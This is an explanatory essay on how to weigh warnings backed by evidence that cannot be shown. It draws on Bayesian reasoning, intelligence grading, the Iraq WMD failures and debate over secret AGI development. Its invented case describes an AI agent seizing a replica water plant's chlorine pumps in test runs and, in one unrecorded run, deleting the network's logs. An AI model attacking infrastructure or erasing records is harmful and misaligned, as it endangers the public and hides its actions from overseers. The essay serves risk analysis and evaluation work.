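# Acting on evidence of a risk that cannot be shown to those who must decide

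## Why some evidence of danger cannot be shown

People who guard against serious harm often hold evidence that they may not, or cannot, show to those who must act on it. An intelligence officer warns of an attack but will not name the informant. Engineers find a flaw in a common lock, but publishing it would help burglars before it helped owners. Whoever receives such a warning has to decide whether to spend money, close a facility or delay a product without seeing the evidence. This problem is old in intelligence work and in the courts. It now also arises at companies that develop artificial intelligence, because their own tests can reveal dangers that nobody outside has seen.

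In an invented case, a safety team at a company that builds large AI models tests a new model before its release. The team runs the model as an agent, which means it uses software tools without a person directing each step, against a replica of a water-treatment plant's computer network. In 12 of 40 runs, the model takes control of the pumps that dose the water with chlorine. The team has a full transcript of every run. The transcripts are good evidence of the danger, but they also show how to carry out the attack. Many real plants use the same controllers, the manufacturer has no repair ready, and a competent reader could repeat the attack with a different model or with none. The team wants the company to delay the release and plant operators to take the controllers off the internet, but it cannot safely publish the transcripts to support either request.

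The holder has the evidence and gives the warning, and here that is the team. The recipient hears the warning without seeing the evidence. The first recipient is perhaps the company's chief executive, who has an hour and a two-page memo. These roles change as the warning is passed on. Once the chief executive believes it and telephones a government department, the company is the holder and an official is the recipient. An independent reviewer is a person or body outside the holder's command who sees the evidence and reports a judgement to people who may not see it. The public, who drink the water, usually learn the least.

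### Reasons for withholding

A holder can have several reasons for keeping evidence back, and they do not all license the same things.

Some evidence cannot be shown because it would expose its source. If a report quotes a conversation among four people, all four will learn that one of them talks. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which set classification rules for United States agencies, lets officials classify information about intelligence sources and methods, but only if they expect disclosure to damage national security and can identify or describe the damage. In cases of significant doubt, the information stays unclassified. Officials may not use classification to conceal a violation of law, an administrative error or an embarrassment. Classification lasts ten years by default if the official can name no earlier date, and usually 25 years at most, though the identity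 of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can be protected for longer. Protecting a source can justify withholding where the evidence came from, but not the conclusion, unless the conclusion would itself reveal the source.

Nobody in the invented case supplied anything in confidence, but the transcripts are an information hazard, meaning that spreading the true information in them would cause harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on developers of the most capable AI models, lets a developer redact the safety documents it must publish where public safety or cybersecurity makes that necessary. The law also exempts reports of serious AI incidents from public-records requests. Because California's constitution protects public access to official records, the legislature had to give a reason for the exemption, and it found that such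 reports may contain information that could threaten public safety. But the danger comes from details, such as which controller and which command, so it does not justify withholding the fact that a danger exists. Nor does it justify keeping the details from the controller's manufacturer, who needs them for the repair.

Commercial confidentiality is the reason outsiders trust least. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many details bearing on safety are legitimately confidential, but add that third parties are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". According to *Don't Trust the Process*, developers in a race may be tempted to overstate how well their systems perform or how responsibly they build them, and limited outside access makes that easier. California law lets developers redact text to protect trade secrets, but they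 must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the underlying concern permits, and keep the full text for five years. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines this, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including an unsupervised cyberattack. The company in the invented case could therefore lawfully redact its training methods, but could not lawfully announce that the tests had found nothing.

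Privacy and legal duties restrict what holders of evidence can show, even when they want to share it. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) audits a test for AI models in radiology, using hospital data open only to credentialed researchers. The public version therefore contains no images, patient identifiers or individual records, but it includes aggregate counts, the audit's code and synthetic records on which others can try the code. Contractual duties are weaker than duties under privacy law. In California, a developer of such models may not enforce a contract that stops its risk-assessment staff from reporting to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. This protection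 does not cover disclosures to newspapers or the public.

Finally, some observations cannot be shown because nobody recorded them. The observer is free to describe the observation and how it came about, but cannot honestly present it as a documented result.

### Restricted, unverifiable and weak evidence

The transcripts in the invented case are restricted evidence. The team is able to show them and withholds them only because showing them would do harm. A reviewer with the right clearance could read them in an afternoon and say whether they support the warning.

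Suppose that one engineer remembers a forty-first run, in which the model took control of the pumps and then began to delete the network's logs. The recording failed, and the team has not managed to reproduce the behavior. Her memory is unverifiable evidence, meaning that a reviewer could not check it even after hearing everything she knows. She may well be right, but the reviewer can do little more than ask whether she is careful and whether she told anyone at the time.

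Evidence can also become unverifiable later, through ordinary carelessness. The radiology audit sorted the original work's headline claims by what the surviving files could support, and it marked a claim "unverifiable" when a necessary identity, configuration or source had not survived. A result with an impressive p-value could still be withdrawn if the comparison behind it was not the one reported. These rulings are the audit's own judgments, and nobody has independently repeated them. The "unverifiable" category is still useful, because a holder who says "we cannot show you" may mean that the evidence is locked away or that it no longer exists, and the recipient should ask which.

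Evidence can be fully public and still be weak. Suppose the company publishes the model's high score on a multiple-choice exam about industrial control systems. Anyone can repeat the exam, but the score is only slight evidence that the model can attack a plant, because plenty of people could pass the exam and could not break into anything. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers, recommends asking what a developer claims, what it tested, and whether the test supports the claim. The exam fails on the third question. Keeping such a result secret can make it look stronger than it is, because recipients cannot tell how weak the evidence is.

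### The conflict between accountability and secrecy

The reasons for withholding evidence are all respectable, but a person with no evidence, or with something to hide, would give the same ones. The political theorist Rahul Sagar described the resulting conflict for democracies in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007). Citizens need publicity to hold a government to account, yet a democratic government may legitimately claim a need for secrecy. Elections, public opinion and public debate all depend on information, and secrecy lets officials lawfully withhold it. Sagar's example is Alberto Gonzales, then US Attorney General, who defended a programme of warrantless surveillance by saying that it had been extremely helpful in protecting the country from terrorist attacks. Gonzales said he could give no examples because the programme was highly classified. Sagar calls this an appeal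 to suppressed evidence.

Sagar thinks citizens cannot disregard every claim based on secret evidence as a general policy. They authorise state secrecy because they accept that some information has to stay secret, so they contradict themselves if they then ignore information just because it is secret. He concludes that they need either access to the evidence or confidence that officials have withheld it fairly.

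Before releasing secret evidence, somebody must estimate the harm that release would do. Nobody can make that estimate in public without revealing the secret, so the executive makes it, although the executive's good faith was the point in question. Sagar likens this to asking the suspect for the evidence. A legislative committee or a court could examine the evidence on the public's behalf, but members of a secret committee may not take a disagreement to the newspapers, so citizens cannot tell an honest majority from a collusive one. If the public waits for the secrets to expire, those who control declassification choose the date, and the truth may come out after the damage is done. According to Sagar, democracies in practice rely on leaks to the press, whose anonymous sources are as hard to check as the officials.

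Sagar was writing about national intelligence, and a company's secrets have no mandate from voters, but the same structure applies. Under the California Legislature's rules, the developer initially judges which redactions are necessary, though the full text survives for any investigator who gains access to it. The invented case also shows a gap in the rules. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a model. If the team persuades the company to delay the release, that duty does not yet arise, and the plant operators may hear nothing while their controllers remain unchanged.

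One step in Sagar's argument seems too strong for a recipient who has to act. He holds that citizens lack "a good and sufficient reason" to trust overseers whose information they cannot see. That is persuasive if trust has to be complete. A plant operator deciding whether to unplug some equipment for a month can act on much less than complete trust, but needs a way to describe degrees of belief.

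### Degrees of belief

The prior probability of a claim is how likely someone judges it to be before a new piece of evidence arrives, and the posterior probability is how likely they judge it afterwards. Odds express the same thing as a ratio: a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence itself. It is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The three fit together in one line, a form of Bayes' rule:

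posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Before testing, the team put the probability that the model could seize the pumps of a real plant at 10%. If the model can do this, the team thinks there was an 80% chance of a result as strong as 12 successes in 40 runs. If it can't, the team puts the chance of such a result at 10%, because a replica may be easier to attack than a real plant. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 10, or 8, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of about 47%.

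The exam score is weaker evidence than the transcripts. Suppose a high score has a 60% chance if the model is dangerous and a 50% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, and the probability that the model is dangerous rises from 10% to about 12%. Evidence is weak when its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The transcripts are strong evidence, but they leave the team at roughly even odds because the prior probability was low.

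The operator cannot use the team's figure of 8, because the operator has not seen the transcripts and knows only that the team gave a warning. How strong that warning is as evidence depends on the false-warning rate, the probability that the team would have given it if the risk were not real.

### How much outsiders can check at present

The invented company has a reason for not showing its transcripts. Outsiders also cannot check much of what AI developers publish about their models, though most of it is less dangerous than those transcripts. In *From Claim to Check* (2026), Archie Chaudhury audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers to see whether a reader could validate them using only the information released with them. The audit scored each claim on a six-field rubric for whether a reader could reproduce it. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable.

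The figure is rough, because Chaudhury worked alone with a custom rubric and calls the audit a proof of concept. Even if the 61 claims were a random draw, a sample that small would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 13% to 33%. A claim that fails the rubric may also be true. But a larger audit also found that most claims fell short of its standard. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule used a three-point scale to grade 412 claims from model cards (the short fact sheets that accompany published models) and from reports of a public benchmark suite. Mahule found 38.1% of all claims well supported, but only 26.3% of safety claims. "Well supported" is not the same test as "directly verifiable", so the overall percentage can't be compared directly with Chaudhury's. The low score for safety claims matters more here, since a worried recipient would most want to check those.

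Outside assessors do not supply the missing evidence. Brundage and colleagues point out that most work from public information and products, which rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

Secrecy accounts for only part of this. The most common failures Chaudhury found were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the setting in which the developer ran the evaluation. Only the lack of access could be due to restrictions on evidence, and the developer may simply not have bothered to provide it. A developer can clarify the wording and describe the procedure fully without publishing anything dangerous. For the water-plant tests, that would mean stating how many runs there were, what counted as taking control of the pumps, and how closely the replica matched a real plant.

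## Testing the evidence before warning anyone

The water-plant team has its transcripts and puts the danger at about 47%. Before it warns anyone, it should try hard to prove itself wrong, because few other people will get the chance. Outside experts can point out a mistake in a scientist's published work, but a mistake in restricted evidence may reach a head of government before anyone competent has looked for it. This happened several times before the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

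### Six checks

A careful team traces each item of evidence to its origin, grades the source and the content separately, checks whether several items share an origin, lists rival explanations, and appoints someone to argue against the finding. It states a probability only after these steps, and states its confidence in that figure separately. The order matters because the team can't grade a source it hasn't identified, and its probability will be wrong if it counts three reports from the same origin as independent.

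Tracing means writing down, for every claim in the memo, who or what first recorded it and who handled it afterwards. *From Unreliable Sources*, a paper on how intelligence services should learn from informants, treats reliability as the share of the original information that reaches the end of the chain. If one person passes on half of what she hears and the next passes on 90% of that, 45% is left. Real losses do not multiply so neatly, but long chains do lose a lot. The water-plant team's chain runs from the model's commands to a log, then to a scoring script, then to a sentence in a two-page memo. If the script counts a successful login as control of the pumps, "12 of 40" is wrong however good the transcripts are, so somebody has to read the twelve transcripts.

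Intelligence services often grade each report twice, using the Admiralty Code. A letter from A to E rates the reliability of the source, and a number from 1 to 5 rates the credibility of the content. An F or a 6 means that nobody can judge the source or the content, respectively. The engineer who remembers an unrecorded forty-first run might get a B because her colleagues know she is careful, while her report gets a 6. Grading the two separately stops the team from believing an odd claim just because it likes the person who made it.

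In practice the grades are rough. Analysts reportedly give most sources a B2, which seems favourable but not rash, and they differ over how often a "usually reliable" source is right. In 2003 NATO tried to tie the letter to a source's past record, but an adversary can build a good record with many true but trivial reports and then supply one large lie. *From Unreliable Sources* also objects that analysts write the two marks side by side and never combine them. The mark for content is roughly a prior probability and the mark for the source roughly a likelihood, so a very improbable story may remain improbable even when it comes from a good source.

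Several reports that agree are more persuasive than one, provided they are really separate. Suppose a plant operator starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and then hears three reports of the danger, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reports are independent, the operator multiplies by 4 three times:

1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9, a probability of 88%

If all three reports repeat a single source, the second and third add nothing:

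1/9 × 4 = 4/9, a probability of 31%

An operator who doesn't ask where the reports came from will think the danger very likely when it is less likely than not. The error grows with the number of reports. If the operator wrongly treated them as independent, a hundred reports with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 each would raise the same 10% to more than 99.9%.

Whether reports are independent depends on what shaped their content. If one witness's decision to talk prompts another to come forward, their accounts still count separately as long as neither learned from the other what to say. But people who have never met may agree because they want the same thing. Before Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, its Maronite Christian sources there promised that the population would welcome the troops. They had an interest in saying so whether or not it was true, so their agreement had a likelihood ratio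 close to 1.

Detail makes a claim more credible only when independent sources agree on it. If two strangers each say the same seven-digit number, the chance of a coincidence is one in ten million, so a listener can be fairly sure that something real connects them, even if neither is trustworthy. A detailed story from a single source gives the listener more to doubt, because a detailed claim is less probable at the outset than a vague one.

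The water-plant team's 12 successes all came from one replica, so they are not 12 separate pieces of evidence about real plants. The team was right to give the whole set of runs a single likelihood ratio of 8. It would probably learn more from a few runs on a second replica, built by different engineers from different drawings, than from another 40 on the first.

Next the team lists rival explanations. The replica may still have a factory password that most plants change. The engineers who set up the test may have given the model access that an intruder would lack, or the simulated controller may accept commands that a real one would refuse. For each explanation, the team asks how probable 12 successes would be if it were true. People excited by a finding tend to ask only how probable it would be if the danger were real, which is half of the likelihood ratio. Some explanations are easy to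 test. For example, the team can change the password and run the model again.

The person who argues against the finding needs to see the transcripts, because a critic who sees only the memo can do little more than criticise its wording. The critic also needs the authority to order a test, and the memo should include any objection that remains after testing.

### Saying how likely and how sure

Even after the evidence has been tested, a vaguely worded warning can mislead the people who receive it. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* describes an example from his time on the board that oversaw the drafting of US national intelligence estimates. In March 1951 the board agreed to call a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to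 35 in favour of an attack. This shook the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

With a colleague, Max Foster, Kent drew up a table that tied five phrases to numbers.

| Phrase | Probability | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
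| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

Kent wanted to keep "possible" for important things whose odds nobody could estimate, and he banned phrases such as "serious possibility" and "just possible". Colleagues he nicknamed the poets thought this precision was bogus and said many readers would miss it anyway. Kent conceded the point about readers. David Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on what "probable" and a few equivalents meant, but much disagreement on other terms. The simplest answer is to print the number beside the word. US estimates later carried a legend that converted words into percentage ranges, and the agencies now share an analytic standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203.

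Kent also distinguished three kinds of statement: facts, judgements about things somebody could know, and guesses about things nobody can know yet. The water-plant memo needs all three. It is a fact that the model took control in 12 of 40 test runs. It is a judgement that the chances are about even that the model could seize the pumps of a real plant. Any prediction about whether a criminal will try this within a year is close to a guess, and the transcripts provide little evidence for it.

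Confidence describes how firm the basis for a probability is, and so how much the next good piece of evidence might change it. Everybody is confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but an engineer who knows nothing about a controller might also give a 50% chance that it is vulnerable, with no confidence. The water-plant team could write that it puts the danger at about 47%, with low confidence because every run used the same replica. A chief executive would then know that a second replica would be worth paying for.

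### Iraq: the tubes and the uranium

In October 2002 the US agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgement for senior officials, on Iraq's weapons. Most judged with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and they judged with high confidence that it had biological weapons. After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had probably destroyed its remaining biological agents soon afterwards.

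The Silberman-Robb Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. It accepts that analysts had reason to start with suspicion, because Iraq had used chemical weapons and, before 1991, had hidden a nuclear programme far larger than anyone had guessed. It criticises them for letting a reasonable hypothesis harden into a presumption, until they wanted proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons.

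The nuclear judgement rested mainly on aluminium tubes. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength alloy, and obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, as did the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectors.

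The CIA drew confidence from the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose experts on conventional weapons thought the tubes were highly unlikely to be for rockets. Checking the basis for that opinion would have shown how weak it was. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and the Department of Energy had published the dimensions in August 2001. The Center's two main rocket analysts told the commissioners that they had not known the dimensions or received the department's report.

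Testing the rival explanation would also have taken little effort. Iraq had copied its rocket from an Italian one, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications for comparison. In September 2002 the CIA rejected the idea because it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. A critic with authority to order the comparison could have settled much of the argument before the estimate appeared.

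The tubes fitted the rocket exactly and would have needed substantial changes to work in a centrifuge. Every agency agreed that they could be used in one, and many analysts took this as evidence that Iraq meant to use them that way. But if a rocket programme was more likely than a nuclear one to buy these tubes, the likelihood ratio was below 1, and the discovery should have lowered the probability of a nuclear programme.

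When Iraq claimed that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story and counted it as evidence that they had a nuclear purpose. The claim could be evidence for a nuclear purpose only if its absence would have been evidence against one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance of a nuclear purpose and an even chance that Iraq will claim the tubes are for rockets. If hearing the claim would raise the 40% to 50%, not hearing it must lower it to 30%, because the two equally likely outcomes have to average 40%. An analyst who would grow more suspicious either way is not learning from the evidence.

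Officials were told that experts disagreed, but not in a way that let them weigh the disagreement. In one assessment the CIA wrote that "some" in the intelligence agencies preferred the rocket explanation, while describing the Army's Center as the national experts. The dissent was also narrower than people tend to remember. Only the State Department's bureau rejected the overall judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. The Department of Energy rejected the argument based on the tubes but still endorsed the conclusion, partly because of reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Its analyst later conceded that the department had not wanted to be seen denying an Iraqi programme on the eve of war. A department protecting its reputation may not draw the conclusion its own evidence supports, which is a reason to give one person the explicit job of arguing the other side.

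The uranium reports failed when traced to their origin and when checked for a shared source. A foreign intelligence service had sent the CIA three reports of a deal between Iraq and Niger. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome papers about the supposed deal, and the State Department's intelligence bureau soon told the other agencies that it doubted they were genuine. The CIA kept answering officials' questions about the deal for months without examining the papers. When international inspectors received copies, they saw immediately that the papers were forgeries. The signatures and official titles were wrong, and one paper mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA then concluded that its three reports were based on the forgeries and withdrew them all.

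### Iraq: Curveball

The biological judgement depended almost entirely on an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who invented a story that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants and told it to a foreign intelligence service. That service passed the results of its questioning to the human-intelligence branch of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Nobody at the branch tried to find out whether he was telling the truth. Its officials told the Silberman-Robb Commission that they only passed information along, and that analysts validated a source by finding the information credible.

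Analysts grade the reliability of a source separately from the plausibility of the story because a technically plausible story does not show that its teller was present. In the October 2002 estimate, the agencies described Curveball as a defector whom they deemed credible. They apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would take "credible" to mean that he was trustworthy.

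There were reasons to doubt him. The foreign service had refused to let the Americans meet him, partly because, it said, he spoke no English. An American who met him in May 2000 found his English excellent and noticed that he had a hangover. By early 2001 the foreign service was calling him out of control and could not find him. In April 2002 a second service told the CIA that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators, though it still leaned towards believing much of what he said. Satellite images showed a wall across the route his mobile plants supposedly took. The analysts supposed that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them, and did not seriously consider that he was lying.

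The agencies said that multiple sources had reported the mobile plants. About a hundred of the reports came from Curveball, and three other people supplied one each. One of the three later withdrew his story. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but failed to recall his report, and analysts were using it again by July. A search for shared origins would have shown that nearly all the reports came from one man, and that at least one of the apparent confirmations was worthless. The commissioners found the same fault in the President's daily briefings, where repeated reports from one source looked like confirmation.

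*From Unreliable Sources* suggests that tracing the reports on Iraqi weapons would have led to political organisations in the West, but this does not seem to be true of Curveball's reports. According to The New York Sun's *Libya May Be Hiding Germs, Chemicals, Report Warns*, which quotes the commissioners, the CIA's later investigation found no connection between him and the Iraqi National Congress. His reports had a common source, but no one had coordinated them.

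Meanwhile the wording grew firmer. In December 2000 the agencies wrote that credible reporting from a single source "suggests" production, but that they could not confirm it. In September 2002 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told senators "we know". The October estimate stated with high confidence that Iraq "has" biological weapons. Most of the evidence added since December 2000 was more reports from the same man. If the authors had been required to state their confidence separately and give reasons, they would have had to mention that they relied on someone whom American officials had met once and never properly questioned.

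On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council. The National Security Archive notes that both major American investigations concluded that his claim about biological weapons rested mainly on Curveball. Powell had been trying to remove doubtful material from the speech, but nobody told him that the exile group's source was a known fabricator, or that CIA operations officers had serious doubts about Curveball.

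Who failed to pass on those doubts is still in dispute. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* summarises the testimony. One officer recalled warning the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, that Curveball might be a fabricator. Another described telephoning Tenet at about midnight before the speech to warn against relying on Curveball. McLaughlin and Tenet told the commissioners that they did not recall the warnings. James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's operations side, knew that Curveball was hard to handle but did not know how much of the biological case rested on him. A written record listing each claim in the speech with its sources and their grades would have shown both the doubts about Curveball and how much of the case depended on him.

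A British review under Lord Butler found similar weaknesses. *Iraq Intelligence 'Seriously Flawed'* (Cordon, 2004) reports that the review found the intelligence in March 2002, when the government began to consider military action, was not robust enough to show that Iraq was breaking UN disarmament resolutions. Britain later withdrew key claims that relied on human sources in Iraq, including one about recent production of biological agents.

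The American commissioners found no political pressure on analysts' judgements, but The Vindicator's *INTELLIGENCE Report* notes that they had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. The six checks would not have proved that Iraq had no weapons. Careful analysts in 2002 might still have concluded that it probably had them, since even most of the sceptics in government thought so. But they would have expressed low confidence and acknowledged how little recent evidence there was.

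### Why small circles miss their own errors

The American government already had most of the facts that could have corrected the estimate, but they stayed in separate agencies. The Department of Energy had the rocket's dimensions, the State Department had doubts about the Niger papers, and the CIA's operations staff had doubts about Curveball. The messages about Curveball's behaviour, for instance, reached the CIA's own biological weapons analysts but no analysts outside the agency. A small closed circle is even less likely to find such an error, because it has fewer members who might know a fact that would expose it, and they usually share an employer, a project and a set of assumptions. They may also trust a report more because it is secret.

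The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, expects AI companies to repeat the pattern with higher stakes. By AGI (artificial general intelligence) he means a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He predicts that whichever company builds one will hide it for months because it fears public anger, rivals and being shut down by the government. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which worries to take seriously, and the White House would hesitate to bring in many outside experts because any of them might leak the secret. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a dangerous system that its makers believe to be safe, partly because they would want to believe they had not taken huge risks.

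To involve far more people, Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish what their best internal systems can do and why they think those systems are safe, let employees criticise those reasons in public, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models. He guesses that this would bring between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem, and says he is not confident in the argument as a whole.

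Kokotajlo used to hold the opposite view, that openness would speed up a reckless race, and one reader of the essay pressed that objection on him. Rivals can learn from published results and working models which research directions pay off, use them to raise money, and train their own systems on a leader's outputs. Outside access also creates opportunities for misuse. Kokotajlo answers that rivals are already racing about as fast as they can, and that foreign governments will find out anyway. He cites the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb and was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The reader doubted that American companies spy on one another so well. Other participants replied that monitoring could limit misuse, and that the real question was whether a closer race would make companies spend less on safety. The dispute largely depends on how much rivals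 would gain, which nobody in the exchange measured.

Iraq gives some support to each side. The inspectors recognised the Niger forgeries as soon as they had copies, which suggests that a few competent outsiders can help a great deal. But the United States, with fifteen intelligence agencies, wrongly believed that Iraq had the weapons, and so did other countries' major services. Adding people who hold the same assumption, or who cannot see the decisive file, does not help much. Kokotajlo's remedy would be reckless for the water-plant team if it covered the transcripts, since showing them to ten thousand readers would amount to publishing them. He makes a similar distinction himself. He wants outsiders to see what a system can do and why its makers think it is safe, but he wants to keep its weights, the files that would let someone else run it, from terrorists.

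The team can do much of the testing without showing the transcripts to anyone outside the company. It can find a colleague who knows industrial controllers and had no part in the tests. The colleague first gets the replica's drawings and the test procedure without the result, and writes down how many of the 40 runs should succeed and what would make the test misleading. The colleague then reads the transcripts. A second group can rebuild the replica from the manufacturer's documents and repeat the runs, which can reveal a flaw common to all the original runs that rereading the transcripts would not. Whoever argues against the finding should report to someone other than the team's manager. Outside reviewers may come later, and a written record of this work will help them.

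The team should name any dissenters in the memo and state what they know, so that a specialist's objection is not reduced to "some disagree". The team also needs a list of the memos and briefings that use each item of evidence. Then, if the scoring script turns out to be faulty, someone can tell every reader that the figure has changed. The Defense Intelligence Agency lacked such a routine, which is how a known fabricator's report got back into a national estimate.

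The controllers stay exposed while the team tests the evidence. If the danger looks too urgent to wait for the results, the team can give a provisional warning at once and list the checks it has not yet done.

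## How far to believe a warning that cannot be checked

Suppose the water-plant team finishes its checks and the company calls a plant operator to warn that an AI model can take over the plant's chlorine controllers. The company asks the operator, who has never met the team, to disconnect the controllers from the internet, but will not describe the attack or send the transcripts.

### What a warning is worth

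Before the call, the operator thought there was a 2% chance that an AI model could do this. The team started higher, at 10%, but operators hear many alarms about computer security and most come to nothing. Bayes' rule works as before, with the warning itself as the evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the warning if the risk is real ÷ probability of the warning if it is not)

A warning's likelihood ratio is the rate of warnings when the risk is real divided by the rate of false warnings. A careful team might warn in 90% of cases where a risk is real and 5% of cases where it is not, which gives a ratio of 18. Its warning would raise the operator's odds that the risk is real from 1:49 (2%) to 18:49 (27%). A jumpy team might also warn in 90% of real cases but give false warnings in 45% of the others. Its ratio is only 2, so its warning would raise the odds to 2:49 (4%).

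The same result comes from counting cases. Out of 10,000 alleged dangers, 2% are real.

| | Careful team | Jumpy team |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 200 real dangers | 180 | 180 |
| Warnings about the 9,800 unreal dangers | 490 | 4,410 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 27% | 4% |

The careful team warns about only one in twenty of the dangers that aren't real, yet nearly three out of four of its warnings are wrong. People easily confuse these two figures. When real dangers are rare, even a good team's warnings will usually be wrong, but they may still be well worth hearing.

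The two teams catch the same share of real dangers, so the operator needs to ask whether the team would have called even if there were no danger. The prior probability also matters a great deal. If the operator had started with a 10% probability of danger, perhaps because of a published fault in the same make of controller, the careful team's warning would have raised it to 67%.

The false-warning rate limits how far any such warning can raise the operator's estimate of the risk. The probability of a warning when the risk is real cannot exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the false-warning rate. For the careful team the limit is 1/0.05, or 20, which would raise the operator's estimate from 2% to 29%. That is only two percentage points higher than if the team caught nine in ten real dangers. For the jumpy team the limit is about 2.2, which would raise the estimate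 to only about 4%.

This limit does not depend on the strength of the hidden evidence. Anyone who read the transcripts might put the danger at 99.9%, but the operator cannot read them, and a team that had wrongly convinced itself of the danger could make the same telephone call. To raise the operator's estimate from 2% to 50%, the team would need a ratio of 49, which requires a false-warning rate of about 2% or less. Raising it to 90% would require a rate of about 1 in 440, and few teams could convince a stranger that they raise false alarms so rarely.

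A warning can therefore be much weaker evidence than the test result behind it. The team's result had an 80% chance of occurring if the danger was real and a 10% chance if it was not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. If the operator knew that the team warns whenever it gets such a result and never otherwise, the warning would have the same ratio and would raise the operator's estimate of the probability that the danger is real to 14%. Now suppose the operator suspects that, after a weaker result, the team would still have found a reason to warn one time in five. The chance of a warning becomes 84% if the danger is real (80% plus a fifth of the remaining 20%) and 28% if it is not (10% plus a fifth of the remaining 90%). The ratio falls to 3 and the operator's estimate rises only to about 6%, even though the transcripts are as good as before.

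Suppose an operator does not know whether a caller is from the careful team or the jumpy one, and thought the two equally likely before the call. The operator should then put the chance that the warning is right at 7%, not the 15% or so that comes from averaging 27% and 4%. The jumpy team gives far more warnings, so once a warning arrives, there is an 87% chance that it came from that team. Evidence of which team is calling would help the operator more than further emphasis from the caller.

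### What the holder wants

People give more false warnings when they gain from them, so a holder's interests affect the false-warning rate. Those interests also limit how much detail a recipient can learn. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed speaker who sends a message to a listener, whose action then affects them both. The message is what economists call cheap talk, meaning that it costs nothing to send and the listener cannot check it.

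In the standard example, the severity of a danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the speaker knows the severity. The listener chooses how strongly to respond, on the same scale. The listener wants the response to equal the severity, while the speaker wants it to be higher by a fixed amount, the bias *b*. Each loses the square of the difference between the actual response and the one they wanted.

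Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the team tries to report exact figures. When it finds a severity of 0.5 it wants a response of 0.6, so it reports 0.6. The operator expects this and subtracts 0.1, the team then adds more, and soon the figures mean nothing. But the team may still be able to use two coarse messages honestly, "mild" for anything below some split *a* and "severe" for anything above it. An operator who hears "mild" responds at the middle of the lower range, *a*/2, and one who hears "severe" responds at the middle of the upper range, (1 + *a*)/2. For the team to have no reason to cheat, a team that finds a severity of exactly *a* must like the two responses equally. Its preferred response, *a* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between them:

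*a* + *b* = ½ [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2], which gives *a* = ½ − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the split between "mild" and "severe" is at 0.3, and the operator's responses are 0.15 and 0.65. A team that finds 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from each of them. The team prefers the response to "mild" below 0.3 and the response to "severe" above it, so it tells the truth. When the bias reaches 0.25, the split falls to 0, and the operator would learn nothing because the team would say "severe" whatever it had found.

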